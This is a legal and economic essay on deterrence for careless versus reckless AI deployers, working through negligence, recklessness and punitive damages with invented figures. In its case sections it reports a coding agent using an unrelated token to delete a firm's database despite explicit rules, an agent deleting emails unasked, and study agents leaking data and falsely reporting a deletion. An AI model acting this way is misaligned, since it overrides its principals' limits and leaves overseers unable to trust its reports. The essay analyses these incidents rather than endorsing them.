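# Should careless AI deployers be deterred as strongly as reckless ones?

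## Careless and reckless deployers, and how law deters them

An AI deployer is a person or firm that puts an AI system to use, for itself or for its customers. For example, a letting agency that adds a chatbot to its website to answer tenants' questions is a deployer. Some statutes and bills call the deployer an operator or a user. The developer is whoever trained the original model and released it or sells access to it. A deployer can hurt people by failing to notice a danger that a sensible person would have noticed, or by noticing it and carrying on. Courts and legislatures generally treat the deployer who knew of the danger as the worse offender. Whether that deployer also needs the stronger deterrent is a separate question.

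Some deployers change the model before they use it. A fine-tuner trains an existing model on extra data to alter what it does. A legal software company, for example, might train one on several thousand leases so that it drafts leases well. Other deployers download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and alter without the developer's involvement. A medical practice might run such a model on its own computer to write up consultations, so that patients' details never leave the building. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical uses of fine-tuned open-weight models, and lists control over sensitive data as one of the attractions.

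They also describe a drawback of open-weight models, which is that nobody can recall one after its release and the developer cannot make anyone install an update. A company that hosts a closed model can push a fix to every customer at once. With an open-weight model, the practice keeps whatever flaws its copy had on the day of the download until it addresses them itself. Those flaws can do more harm when the system is an agent, which can use tools and take actions such as editing files with little or no human oversight.

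Many people harmed by AI have no contract with the deployer, and some do not know that AI is involved. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who is subject to an AI system without knowing it. If the people at risk could bargain with the firm over its precautions, a possibility Li, Faure and Havu (2022) raise in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, the law would have little to add. Where they cannot, liability makes the firm pay after the harm occurs. Li and colleagues take deterrence to be the main economic purpose of liability.

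In the United States, tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already applies to deployers without any AI statute. It puts a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a firm owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. The article is about developers and leaves users and fine-tuners to later work, but deployers owe the same duty. Herbosch, who treats developers and deployers as separate defendants, concludes that tort law mostly fits AI as it stands but needs targeted changes.

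### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade harmful conduct by what the actor wanted, knew or ought to have known. The definitions in the table follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often do. The Hawaii Supreme Court adopted its definitions of intent and recklessness in *Guieb v. Guieb* (Eddins, 2025). Compensatory damages are money meant to make up for the victim's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish and deter.

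| Rung | What it means | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, as purpose | The actor wants the harm | Compensation, often punitive damages, often prison |
| Intent, as knowledge | The actor does not want the harm but knows it is practically certain | Much the same |
| Recklessness | The actor knows of the risk, or knows facts that make it obvious, and skips a precaution so light beside the risk that skipping it shows indifference | Compensation, possible punitive damages, prison for some offences |
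| Gross negligence | Especially bad carelessness, short of recklessness | Compensation, punitive damages in some states, prison only under particular statutes |
| Negligence | The actor fails to take reasonable care, whether or not aware of the risk | Compensation, and a regulator's fine if the actor also broke a safety rule |
| Strict liability | The actor caused the harm, however careful it was | Compensation, and fines for some regulatory offences |

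Compensation does not normally increase with culpability. A deployer that destroys $2 million worth of somebody's records owes $2 million in compensation whether it was careless or malicious. Its culpability affects what it owes on top of that.

For punitive damages, Eddins requires clear and convincing evidence (a higher standard than the usual civil one) that the defendant intended harm, recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of it, or otherwise acted outrageously or maliciously. Even then, the jury may decline to award them. Earlier Hawaii case law had already ruled out punitive damages for mere inadvertence, mistakes and errors of judgment. But because outrageous conduct also qualifies, a Hawaii plaintiff who sues for negligence, or under strict liability for a defective product, can still win punitive damages if the defendant behaved badly enough, so the type of claim is a poor guide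 to what a deployer will pay.

A defendant found more culpable can also lose some of its defenses. *Hawaii Supreme Court Reinstates Full Verdict For Smoker With Lung Cancer* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a case in which a jury awarded a smoker $6 million in compensation and $8 million in punitive damages against a tobacco company. The trial judge cut the compensation by nearly half because the smoker was partly at fault. The state's supreme court restored the full amount because the jury had found an intentional tort, so comparative fault should not have applied.

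Criminal law also grades fault. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, has four grades: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. If a statute does not name a state of mind for an offence, the Code requires at least recklessness, so carelessness is a crime only where the legislature has specifically made it enough. Even then, the carelessness must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so plenty of conduct that would lose a civil suit is not a crime. The Code mostly limits criminal liability without fault to minor violations, or to offences under other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

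Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless person "consciously disregards" the risk. The Restatement definition also covers someone who knew facts that would have made the risk obvious to another person in the same position. A deployer's manager who read a pile of error reports but never recognized the risk might therefore be reckless in a civil court and only negligent in a criminal one.

Strict liability is unusual because it doesn't require fault. American courts apply one form of it to abnormally dangerous activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to the community, and they seldom add new activities to the list. Regulators can fine a firm for breaking a safety rule before anyone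 gets hurt, whereas a tort suit can be brought only after someone has been harmed.

### What counts as reasonable care

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and the best-known account of that phrase comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines badly, six barges broke adrift together, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak.

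Was the barge's owner careless to leave it unattended? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. Calling these P, L and B, an owner who skips the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour where barges were constantly on the move. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand gave no figures for B, P or L, and he offered the algebra only as something that might "possibly" help. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter in an open law casebook, reproduces the Restatement's test, which lists the same three considerations as primary factors but leaves out the multiplication.

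Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists have refined the formula to compare B with the harm the precaution would prevent, which is the fall in probability times the loss. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives an example. An accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. The injurer can remove the risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40. If neither does anything, both are negligent, since $60 is less than $100 and $40 is less than $50. But if the victim has already spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so an injurer who declines to spend $60 to remove it is not negligent.

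What one party should do can thus depend on what another has already done, which will matter when a developer and a deployer could each have prevented the same accident. Feldman and Kim describe this test as contingent on the other party's actual behaviour, and argue that Hand's use of it could lead people to settle on inefficient precautions. The standard economic model instead assumes that the other party behaves efficiently. Both versions of the formula determine only whether someone was negligent, and who then pays depends on the liability rule in force.

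### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model and lets it act as an agent in a client's records. The figures are invented round numbers.

If the agent fails badly, for example by corrupting or exposing the records, the failure costs other people $2 million. For $20,000 a year, the firm could test the agent on copies of the records first and limit what it can open and change. These precautions would reduce the chance of a bad failure in any year from 3% to 1%. The deployment earns the firm $60,000 a year before the cost of the precautions.

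| Per year | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $2 million failure | 3% | 1% |
| Expected harm to others | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $20,000 |
| Earnings less precautions and expected harm | $0 | $20,000 |

The precautions cost $20,000 and prevent $40,000 of expected harm, so a firm that skips them is negligent. Skipping them would be reasonable only if they cost more than $40,000 or if the loss from a failure were below $1 million. Because a 1% risk remains even with the precautions, a firm that has tested and limited its agent may still cause a $2 million loss without having been negligent.

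The bottom row compares earnings with harm to everyone. The deployment leaves the world $20,000 a year better off if the firm runs it carefully. Without precautions, it adds nothing on balance, but the firm still takes in $60,000 if nobody makes it pay for the harm.

Nothing in the table depends on what the firm's owner was thinking. An owner who never considered testing looks careless. If an engineer had warned the owner in writing that the agent could wreck the client's records, and the owner went ahead without testing to save $20,000, the owner would look reckless. The risk, the loss and the missing precautions are the same in both cases.

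### Three meanings of "as strongly"

The firm responds to its expected liability, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount payable. This can be much smaller than expected harm, because some victims never learn what caused their loss, cannot prove it, or do not sue. If every failure led to full compensation, the firm without precautions would face an expected liability of 3% of $2 million, or $60,000 a year. If only half of all failures did, the figure would be $30,000.

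Deterring careless deployers "as strongly" as reckless ones could mean making both pay the same amount for the same harm. After a failure, each owner pays $2 million, and the engineer's warning doesn't change the amount. Ordinary compensation already works this way, but punitive damages would make the reckless owner pay more.

Equal deterrence could also mean giving both the same expected liability, and equal payments may not be enough to do that. Suppose the careless owner keeps ordinary activity logs and victims succeed after 80% of failures, while the reckless owner has switched the logs off and victims succeed after only 40%. At $2 million a failure, the careless owner expects to pay $48,000 a year and the reckless one $24,000. The reckless owner would have to pay $4 million per successful claim to face the same expected liability, which is one reason a penalty may exceed the harm. But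 the reckless owner's victims could easily be the ones more likely to succeed, since a written warning in the owner's files would help prove their case.

The phrase could instead refer to enforcement effort, meaning the hours that inspectors, investigators and prosecutors spend on each kind of deployer. A regulator that can carry out a hundred inspections a year might divide them evenly between firms that have had safety warnings and firms that have not. If inspectors find missing precautions more easily where a warning tells them what to look for, the chance of a fine would still differ between the two groups. A legislature can equalise any one of these and leave the others very unequal. For instance, a statute that sets a single fine for every breach fixes the amount but not how often deployers will have to pay it.

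## Telling careless deployment from reckless deployment

Whether a deployer was careless or reckless depends mostly on what it knew, and the two main American tests differ on how much knowledge is enough. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the reckless person and the negligent person both take a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and fall far below the expected standard of conduct. The reckless person is aware of the risk, while the negligent person should be but isn't. Lawyers call this a subjective test because it depends on what was in the defendant's mind. A prosecutor who proves recklessness has also proved negligence, so a defendant can't defeat a negligence charge by showing that it knew about the risk.

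The Restatement's test is partly objective, because it is enough to know facts that would make the risk obvious to others. It also requires the burden of the skipped precaution to be very slight compared with the risk.

That condition could save the owner in the running example, even after the engineer's written warning. Skipping the precautions is negligent, but their $20,000 cost is not slight compared with the $40,000 of expected harm they would prevent. Suppose, though, that the firm could switch off the agent's power to delete records for $500, and that this alone would cut the yearly chance of a failure from 3% to 2%. That would prevent $20,000 of expected harm, and an owner who had read the warning would struggle to explain why it wasn't worth doing. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore has good reason to look for the cheapest precaution the deployer didn't take.

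Rapp (2008), in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, objected to a late draft of this test because it could label someone reckless for taking a very small risk if the precaution was little enough burden. Rapp thought such conduct inefficient but not immoral, and expected many courts to resist the test. Hawaii's supreme court has since adopted it, but older wording is still used elsewhere. California's notes for judges, in Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, quote the previous Restatement, which requires only that the defendant had "reason to know" the relevant facts.

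Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately not checking it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. If staff report missing records and the owner tells them not to open the agent's logs, the owner can't plead ignorance of what the logs contain. The rule doesn't apply to an owner who never suspected a problem. It matters mainly for offences that require knowledge, because an owner with suspicions strong enough to meet it is probably already reckless.

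### What each company knew at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small firm whose software lets car rental businesses take bookings and track vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the firm's live database in nine seconds. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the firm's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The volume held the live data and its backups. When customers arrived to collect their cars the next morning, the rental businesses had no record of these customers.

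Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and writes that the firm had no idea it could also delete data. If so, PocketOS did not know the fact that would have made the danger obvious, and leaving the token where an agent could read it was careless at most. The lack of a recent backup is harder to excuse. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. A firm that had read that warning and still kept no recent copy elsewhere would be close to reckless, since a second copy costs little. Crane calls the warning "buried", which suggests that nobody at PocketOS had taken it in.

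PocketOS had also put explicit safety rules in its project settings, and the agent broke them. If a rental business sued, PocketOS's lawyer would cite those rules as evidence of care, but the rental business could cite them as evidence that PocketOS foresaw this sort of damage and relied on a written instruction that the software could break.

The case against Cursor rests on earlier incidents. Crane cites a Cursor team member who, in December 2025, publicly acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict the agent. An agent had deleted files after the user told it to stop. If so, Cursor knew months before the failure at PocketOS that its agents could break through such limits. But a bug in one mode is weak evidence that Cursor knew of the particular failure at PocketOS, and Crane is an aggrieved customer.

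Railway was best placed to see this danger. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the company's account: a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent by software took effect at once. So Railway already knew that people delete things by mistake, and had built the precaution for only one of the two routes. It extended the delay to the other route within days of the accident. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of fault, but the website's delay existed before the accident.

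Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make it obvious which kind of token to choose, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the job needed. Crane says tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds. In Railway's favour, Crane quotes its chief executive as replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which sounds as if the chief executive believed the safeguards worked. Such a belief, if genuine, would probably rule out recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, though not necessarily under the Restatement. Railway later recovered the data, which reduces the loss but doesn't change what anyone knew on 24 April.

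### How a warning changes the same omission

Deployers had some notice of this danger before April. ForkLog reports that in February, Meta researcher Summer Yue asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and it quickly began deleting emails. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, messages and a lasting memory.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested OpenClaw agents more systematically. They set up six agents on isolated machines, with email accounts, a chat server, file storage and unrestricted power to run commands. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. It then reported that the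 secret had been deleted, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The same agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, then handed over the whole email, including the number.

The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help fake an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and did not estimate failure rates, so a court couldn't use their study to estimate P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. The study is more useful as notice to deployers of what can go wrong, and as a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it has done.

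Publishing a warning raises the standard for everyone, because a reasonable deployer keeps up with the known dangers of its tools. An omission that was excusable before the warning may be negligent after it. A deployer is reckless only if it received the warning or knew the underlying facts some other way. Suppose that in June 2026 two firms each leave a token with unrestricted permissions where an agent can access it. At the first, the technical director has forwarded Crane's post to the whole team. At the second, nobody has heard of PocketOS. The second firm is careless, and the first will have trouble persuading a court that it was merely careless. Once someone has questioned a chatbot's invented citations, lawyers who keep defending them worsen their position in the same way.

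A deployer's own earlier accidents are stronger evidence, because it can hardly deny knowing about them. Rapp notes that many courts rely on them, and cites a 2006 Iowa appeal in which one previous accident was not enough to support recklessness. But people tend to count accidents without considering how many could have happened. A company running 1,000 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of failure, will have about ten failures a year. A firm with one agent and a 3% chance will usually have none, so the larger company will look worse in court even though each of its agents is safer.

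### Safeguards that weaken by accident

Fine-tuners can create a danger without noticing it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless material can make those refusals less reliable. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two small open-weight models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on ordinary maths problems, sentiment labels or computer code. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound, with no attacker involved, although the vulnerability depends on the model's audio encoder. One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters, so further training can easily disturb its effects.

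The legal software company that trains a model on leases knows that it has changed the model. That fact would by now make the risk obvious to a machine learning researcher in its position, but it might not to the only programmer at a small firm, in which case the company is negligent at worst. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model may know too little about the original to identify the risks they have added. But if the programmer had read a warning on the model's download page, failing to check whether the new version still refused harmful requests would be much harder to defend.

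### Why a deployer may prefer not to know

If the penalty is heavier for deployers who know their agent is dangerous, a deployer can avoid the heavier penalty by not finding out. Suppose victims of the small firm's agent win compensation after only a quarter of failures, because the other victims never learn what happened or can't prove it. A court adds $2 million in punitive damages if the owner knew the agent was dangerous. The owner would learn of the danger from a quick review that costs almost nothing. An owner who then takes the $20,000 precautions is not negligent and pays nothing after a failure.

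| What the owner does | Payment per successful claim | Expected yearly cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, and skips the precautions | $2 million | $15,000 |
| Looks, and skips the precautions | $4 million | $30,000 |
| Looks, and takes the precautions | $0 | $20,000 |

The punitive damages give an owner who has done the review a financial reason to take precautions, since $20,000 of precautions is cheaper than $30,000 of expected liability. But an owner who skips the review expects to pay only $15,000, so skipping it is the cheapest option. Scrapping the punitive damages would remove this reward for ignorance, but an informed owner would then also expect to pay $15,000 and would have no financial reason to take the precautions. Raising the careless owner's expected liability above $20,000 would remove the reward for ignorance while keeping the incentive to take precautions.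 This is a reason to deter careless deployers more strongly that doesn't depend on how blameworthy they are.

Owners have a similar incentive not to keep records. If activity logs would let victims win after half of all failures, the owner who never looks would expect to pay $30,000 and would do better to take the precautions. But that owner can save money by switching the logs off instead.

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer that investigates its product's risks creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the developer knew it, which exposes the developer to punitive damages. The developer can also cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care, so testing has some legal benefit. Ramakrishnan still expects liability to discourage investigation, and adds that fear of bad publicity does so even without lawsuits. The same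 reasoning applies to deployers, though many of them could buy a test more easily than they could develop one.

The less often victims recover compensation, the stronger the temptation to stay ignorant. If every failure led to full compensation, the owner who never looked would expect to pay $60,000 and would willingly spend $20,000 to avoid it. At PocketOS, the rental businesses noticed the loss by the next morning. A deployer gains more from ignorance when its failures are hard to notice, such as when an agent passes customers' details to strangers.

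The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the *Model Penal Code* drafters' argument that the threat of punishment for negligence gives people a motive to take care before acting and may make them more aware of risks, though the drafters wanted such punishment to be exceptional.

### Taking away the reward for ignorance

One remedy is a fully objective standard, under which the court judges a deployer by what a competent one would have known, regardless of what this one knew. An owner who skips the review would then face the same $4 million as one who does it, and would have no reason to skip it. Rapp lends this approach some support, arguing that people often take risks without conscious thought, so courts can't reliably sort conscious risks from unconscious ones. But an honest but inexpert owner could receive a punishment meant for someone indifferent to other people's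 losses. Courts would also judge after the accident, when, as Rapp notes, people overestimate how likely it was.

Courts could instead hold missing records against the deployer. Under an adverse inference, the jury may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. American federal courts already permit this when someone destroys electronic records to keep them out of a lawsuit. A firm that never switched logging on hasn't destroyed any records, so a legislature would probably have to extend the rule. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the log of what a person and an agent did as the main evidence in such cases. Yao would also make logging that can support a later investigation part of the developer's duty of care, so the deployer would only have to leave it on.

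But logs can be sensitive. A medical practice that runs its own model to keep consultations private would have to store and protect a second copy of what patients said. An automatic inference from missing logs would also be unfair to a firm whose agent deleted them along with everything else, so the firm would need a chance to explain why they are missing.

The third possibility is a duty to test. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some of those who modify models to check them for new dangerous capabilities. Once a test is compulsory, skipping it is a breach whatever the test would have found, and skipping it knowingly starts to look reckless. A California appeals court reasoned similarly in 2016. According to Justia's summary, it held that if a facility knowingly broke staffing rules to cut costs, a jury could treat that as worse than simple negligence. Ramakrishnan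 proposes a version for developers that applies after harm occurs, in which a company that loses a lawsuit pays extra damages if it had not hired independent experts to investigate the risk.

Either version costs money even where tests would find few problems. Testing 10,000 harmless chatbots at $5,000 each would cost $50 million, and Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden small firms disproportionately. Someone also has to decide what counts as an adequate test, or deployers will buy the easiest one to pass. Limiting the duty to agents that can delete records, send money or disclose personal data would exempt many simple chatbots and still cover the small firm in the running example.

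## Setting the size of the penalty

A firm that pays for only some of the failures it causes has too little reason to prevent them. The usual remedy in economics is to make the firm pay more on the occasions when it does pay. Call the harm from one failure H, the chance that the firm has to pay after a failure q, and the amount it then pays D. On average a failure costs the firm q × D, and this equals the harm when

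D = H / q.

In the running example, H is $2 million. If victims succeed after half of all failures, q is 1/2 and the firm should pay $4 million each time they do. If the firm deletes its logs and victims succeed after only a fifth of failures, it should pay $10 million each time. Without precautions, the chance of a failure is 3% a year, so in both cases the firm expects to pay $60,000 a year, which equals the expected harm.

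The idea is at least as old as Bentham, but it owes much of its modern influence to Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker treats a fine as the price of an offence. If catching offenders always worked and cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm that one more offence does to everyone else. Where catching them costs money, Becker adds that cost to the fine. He also notes that economists who write about harms such as pollution almost never mention intent, while lawyers who write about crime always do.

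In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) applied this reasoning to American civil cases. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The punitive part is H/q minus compensation. For a harm of $2 million, that is $2 million when q is 1/2 and $8 million when q is 1/5.

### Escaping liability on purpose or by luck

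The formula does not include the owner's state of mind, so an owner who read the engineer's warning should pay the same as one who never thought about testing, provided their victims are equally likely to succeed in their claims. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that deterrence gives courts no reason to require reprehensible conduct before they award punitive damages. On this view, a defendant that has escaped liability in the past should pay punitive damages even if it escaped by luck.

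Visscher, in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, notes that victims who each lose a little may not find a lawsuit worthwhile, even when their total loss is large. If an agent destroys one client's records at a cost of $2 million, the client will probably sue. If it leaks the details of 20,000 people who each lose $100, the total loss is the same, but hardly anyone will sue. A careless firm can therefore have a very low q without hiding anything.

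Still, people who know they have done wrong have more reason to hide it. Suppose a court awarded $4 million after every successful claim and ignored the deleted logs. The firm would then reduce its expected liability from $60,000 a year to $24,000 by cutting q from 1/2 to 1/5. An award of $10 million would remove that gain. Visscher finds the same logic in the laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian city, from about 2000 BC. An intruder on certain officials' property paid ten shekels of silver if caught by day, but faced death if caught at night.

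Bad conduct doesn't always have a low q. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, spilling oil. According to LexPlug's summary of *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, Exxon knew that the captain had relapsed into drinking and left him in command without monitoring him. But nobody could overlook the spill, and a lawsuit was almost certain. Visscher reports that economists cite the case as one where deterrence did not require punitive damages, though this view has critics. PocketOS's failure was similarly hard to miss.

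If a written warning gives the reckless deployer a higher q than the careless one, the careless deployer pays more under the formula. Craswell (1999) works through such a case in *Deterrence and Damages*. A factory has a 1% chance of a toxic leak, which would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the factory takes a precaution. Victims succeed 25% of the time against a factory that skips the precaution and 10% of the time against one that takes it. Strictly applied, the formula sets damages at $24 million for the factory that skips the precaution and $50 million for the one that takes it.

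Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, suggest that this clash with ordinary ideas of justice may be one reason legal systems don't use the formula. They also mention the difficulty of calculating q for each defendant. With AI agents this would be especially hard, because nobody counts the failures that victims never discover.

### What deliberate harm adds

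Economists do have reasons to deter people more strongly when they mean to cause harm. One concerns effort, and the usual reference for it is *An Economic Theory of Intentional Torts* (Posner and Landes, 1981). Hand's formula treats a precaution as a burden. But someone who sets out to destroy a competitor's records has to work at it and would save that work by stopping, so the burden of preventing the harm is less than zero. In a lecture, Becker makes a similar point about theft. The stolen money only changes hands, but the time and weapons thieves use to take it produce nothing for anyone.

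Another reason is that some gains arguably shouldn't count. If the competitor makes $3 million by destroying $2 million worth of records, it still gains $1 million after paying full compensation, and few people would regard that as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell accept an exception for such malicious gains, although Visscher reports that they expect it to apply rarely, since most harmful acts aren't meant to cause harm. According to Visscher, the economist David Friedman objects that calling a gain illegitimate assumes the act is undesirable, which the analysis was supposed to prove.

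A high penalty can also force people to ask permission. In Visscher's example, if you could take a neighbour's car and pay the market price afterwards, you might take it even if the neighbour values it more than you do. If taking it costs much more than the market price, you will make an offer instead, and the neighbour will sell only if the offer is high enough.

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction for doing what the law forbids. A parking meter fee is a price, while a fine for blocking a fire station is a sanction. Officials who set a price need to measure the harm accurately, because the price affects how much people park. For a sanction, they mainly need to know which conduct to forbid. The amount matters less because, according to Living Economics' summary of the article, the sudden jump in cost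 at the legal line encourages people to comply.

Most of this does not apply to a reckless deployer. The owner in the running example spent no effort on causing harm and saved $20,000 by not testing, which is an ordinary business saving. In *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, written with a grant from Exxon, Diamond (1997) separates malice from recklessness because malicious people can benefit only by hurting the victim, while recklessness can occur in a legitimate business. Diamond finds that any punitive damages reduce efficiency if a rational defendant already bears the full cost of the harm, but may improve efficiency if the defendant bears only part of it.

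The argument about permission applies to some reckless deployers. The owner could have shown the engineer's warning to the client and offered a lower price for an untested agent. By keeping quiet, the owner prevented the client from deciding whether to accept the risk. But the records may also contain details of people who had never heard of the firm, and the owner had no practical way to ask all of them for permission.

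Cooter's distinction also applies to careless deployers. When a precaution is a very small burden compared with the risk, there is little doubt that skipping it is wrong. A court can therefore threaten a large penalty for letting an agent delete every copy of a client's records, and few sensible deployers will give up anything useful as a result. This holds even when a deployer allows the deletion without thinking, because the large penalty is justified by how clear the breach is. A court can often establish that the breach is clear without knowing whether the deployer was aware of the danger.

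### How much is enough under negligence

H/q is the right amount for a firm that has to pay for its failures however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing. In the running example the precautions prevent only $40,000 of expected harm a year, but they wipe out the firm's entire expected liability, including its liability for failures that would have happened anyway. The firm will take them if

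3% × q × D > $20,000.

With D at $2 million, the condition holds whenever q is above 1/3, so ordinary compensation is enough if victims succeed after half of all failures. If they succeed after only a fifth, D has to exceed about $3.3 million, a third of what the full formula requires.

| Chance of paying after a failure (q) | Full formula (H/q) | Punitive part of H/q | Payment that is just enough to make the firm take care |
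|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $0 | $0.7 million |
| 1/2 | $4 million | $2 million | $1.3 million |
| 1/5 | $10 million | $8 million | $3.3 million |

Craswell points out that raising the penalty above the minimum changes nothing for a firm that can be certain of avoiding liability by taking care, so in theory a court could raise it without limit and not make such a firm too cautious. The careful firm still pays nothing for its remaining 1% chance of failure, which is one of the arguments for strict liability.

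The minimum payment is lower when the precaution is cheaper. If the only precaution available were the $500 one, switching off the agent's power to delete records, and q were 1/5, a payment of about $83,000 would be enough to make the firm take it. So, if both owners respond to expected costs in the same way, deterring one who is reckless in the Restatement's sense takes a smaller penalty than deterring a careless one who skipped an expensive precaution.

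An owner who already faces $2 million in compensation would save money by skipping a $500 precaution only if they expected victims to succeed after fewer than one failure in 120. An owner who skips it without expecting this isn't weighing the costs at all. Diamond treats such people separately, giving the example of drunk drivers who know that a risk exists and ignore it. It's not obvious that a larger penalty would make them consider the risk. More frequent inspections might help, as might a setting that stops the agent from deleting anything until someone has confirmed it.

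### When nobody is sure what care requires

The figures above assume that the firm knows what a court will regard as reasonable care, but a deployer of AI agents has few decided cases to go by. Calfee and Craswell show that this uncertainty can give a firm less reason to take care, because it might escape liability even if it is careless. But the firm may also take more care than is worthwhile if each extra precaution makes a court less likely to find it negligent.

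Suppose the small firm has spent its $20,000, leaving a 1% chance of failure, and thinks a court would still find it negligent half the time. Its expected liability is $10,000 a year. For another $6,000 it could hire an outside auditor, who would reduce the chance of failure from 1% to 0.9%. That prevents $2,000 of expected harm, which is less than the audit costs. But a certificate from the auditor would also reduce the firm's chance of losing in court from a half to a tenth. Its expected liability would fall to $1,800, a saving of $8,200, so it buys the audit.

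Doubling the damages makes this worse. The same audit would then save the firm $16,400 a year, so the firm would pay up to that amount to prevent $2,000 of harm.

Craswell's factory example illustrates the same problem with a multiplier. A precaution prevents $10,000 of expected damage. If taking it cuts the factory's chance of paying from 25% to 10%, ordinary compensation already saves the factory exactly $10,000. Multiplying every award by four would raise that saving to $40,000. If the chance of paying fell to 5% instead, the best fixed multiplier would be 0.8, so even full compensation would be slightly too much. The numbers are invented for convenience, but they show that a low q doesn't by itself prove that damages are too low. A court would also need to know how quickly q falls as a deployer takes more care.

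Calfee and Craswell describe an alternative in which a negligent defendant pays only for the harm that its negligence added. The careless firm in the running example has a 3% chance of failure and would still have a 1% chance if it took care, so a court would take a third off the $2 million. Under this rule, firms have no incentive to take too much care, and multiplying by 1/q works as the simple formula suggests. American courts sometimes limit damages like this, but usually only when they know what loss a careful defendant would have caused. After an agent wipes a database, nobody can say whether a careful firm's agent would have wiped it too.

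The size of the distortion in practice is less clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, expect a well-informed firm to adjust its precautions only slightly when the law becomes less certain. In their view, the main effect is that the firm faces a greater risk of official disapproval. They think this explains why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules in return for clear ones. A legislature that wants to raise penalties for careless deployers would remove much of the danger of excessive caution by first publishing a short list of sufficient precautions.

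### Charging in advance for disasters

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a different use for punitive damages. Some AI systems might do more harm than any company could pay for. In Noema magazine, Weil imagines a system that kills a million people. Any award would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the possible harm grows beyond that point.

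Weil therefore proposes collecting part of this liability early, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster the same conduct might have caused. The plaintiff would not have to show malice or recklessness. A summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, pairs these damages with strict liability, so the plaintiff would not have to prove negligence either.

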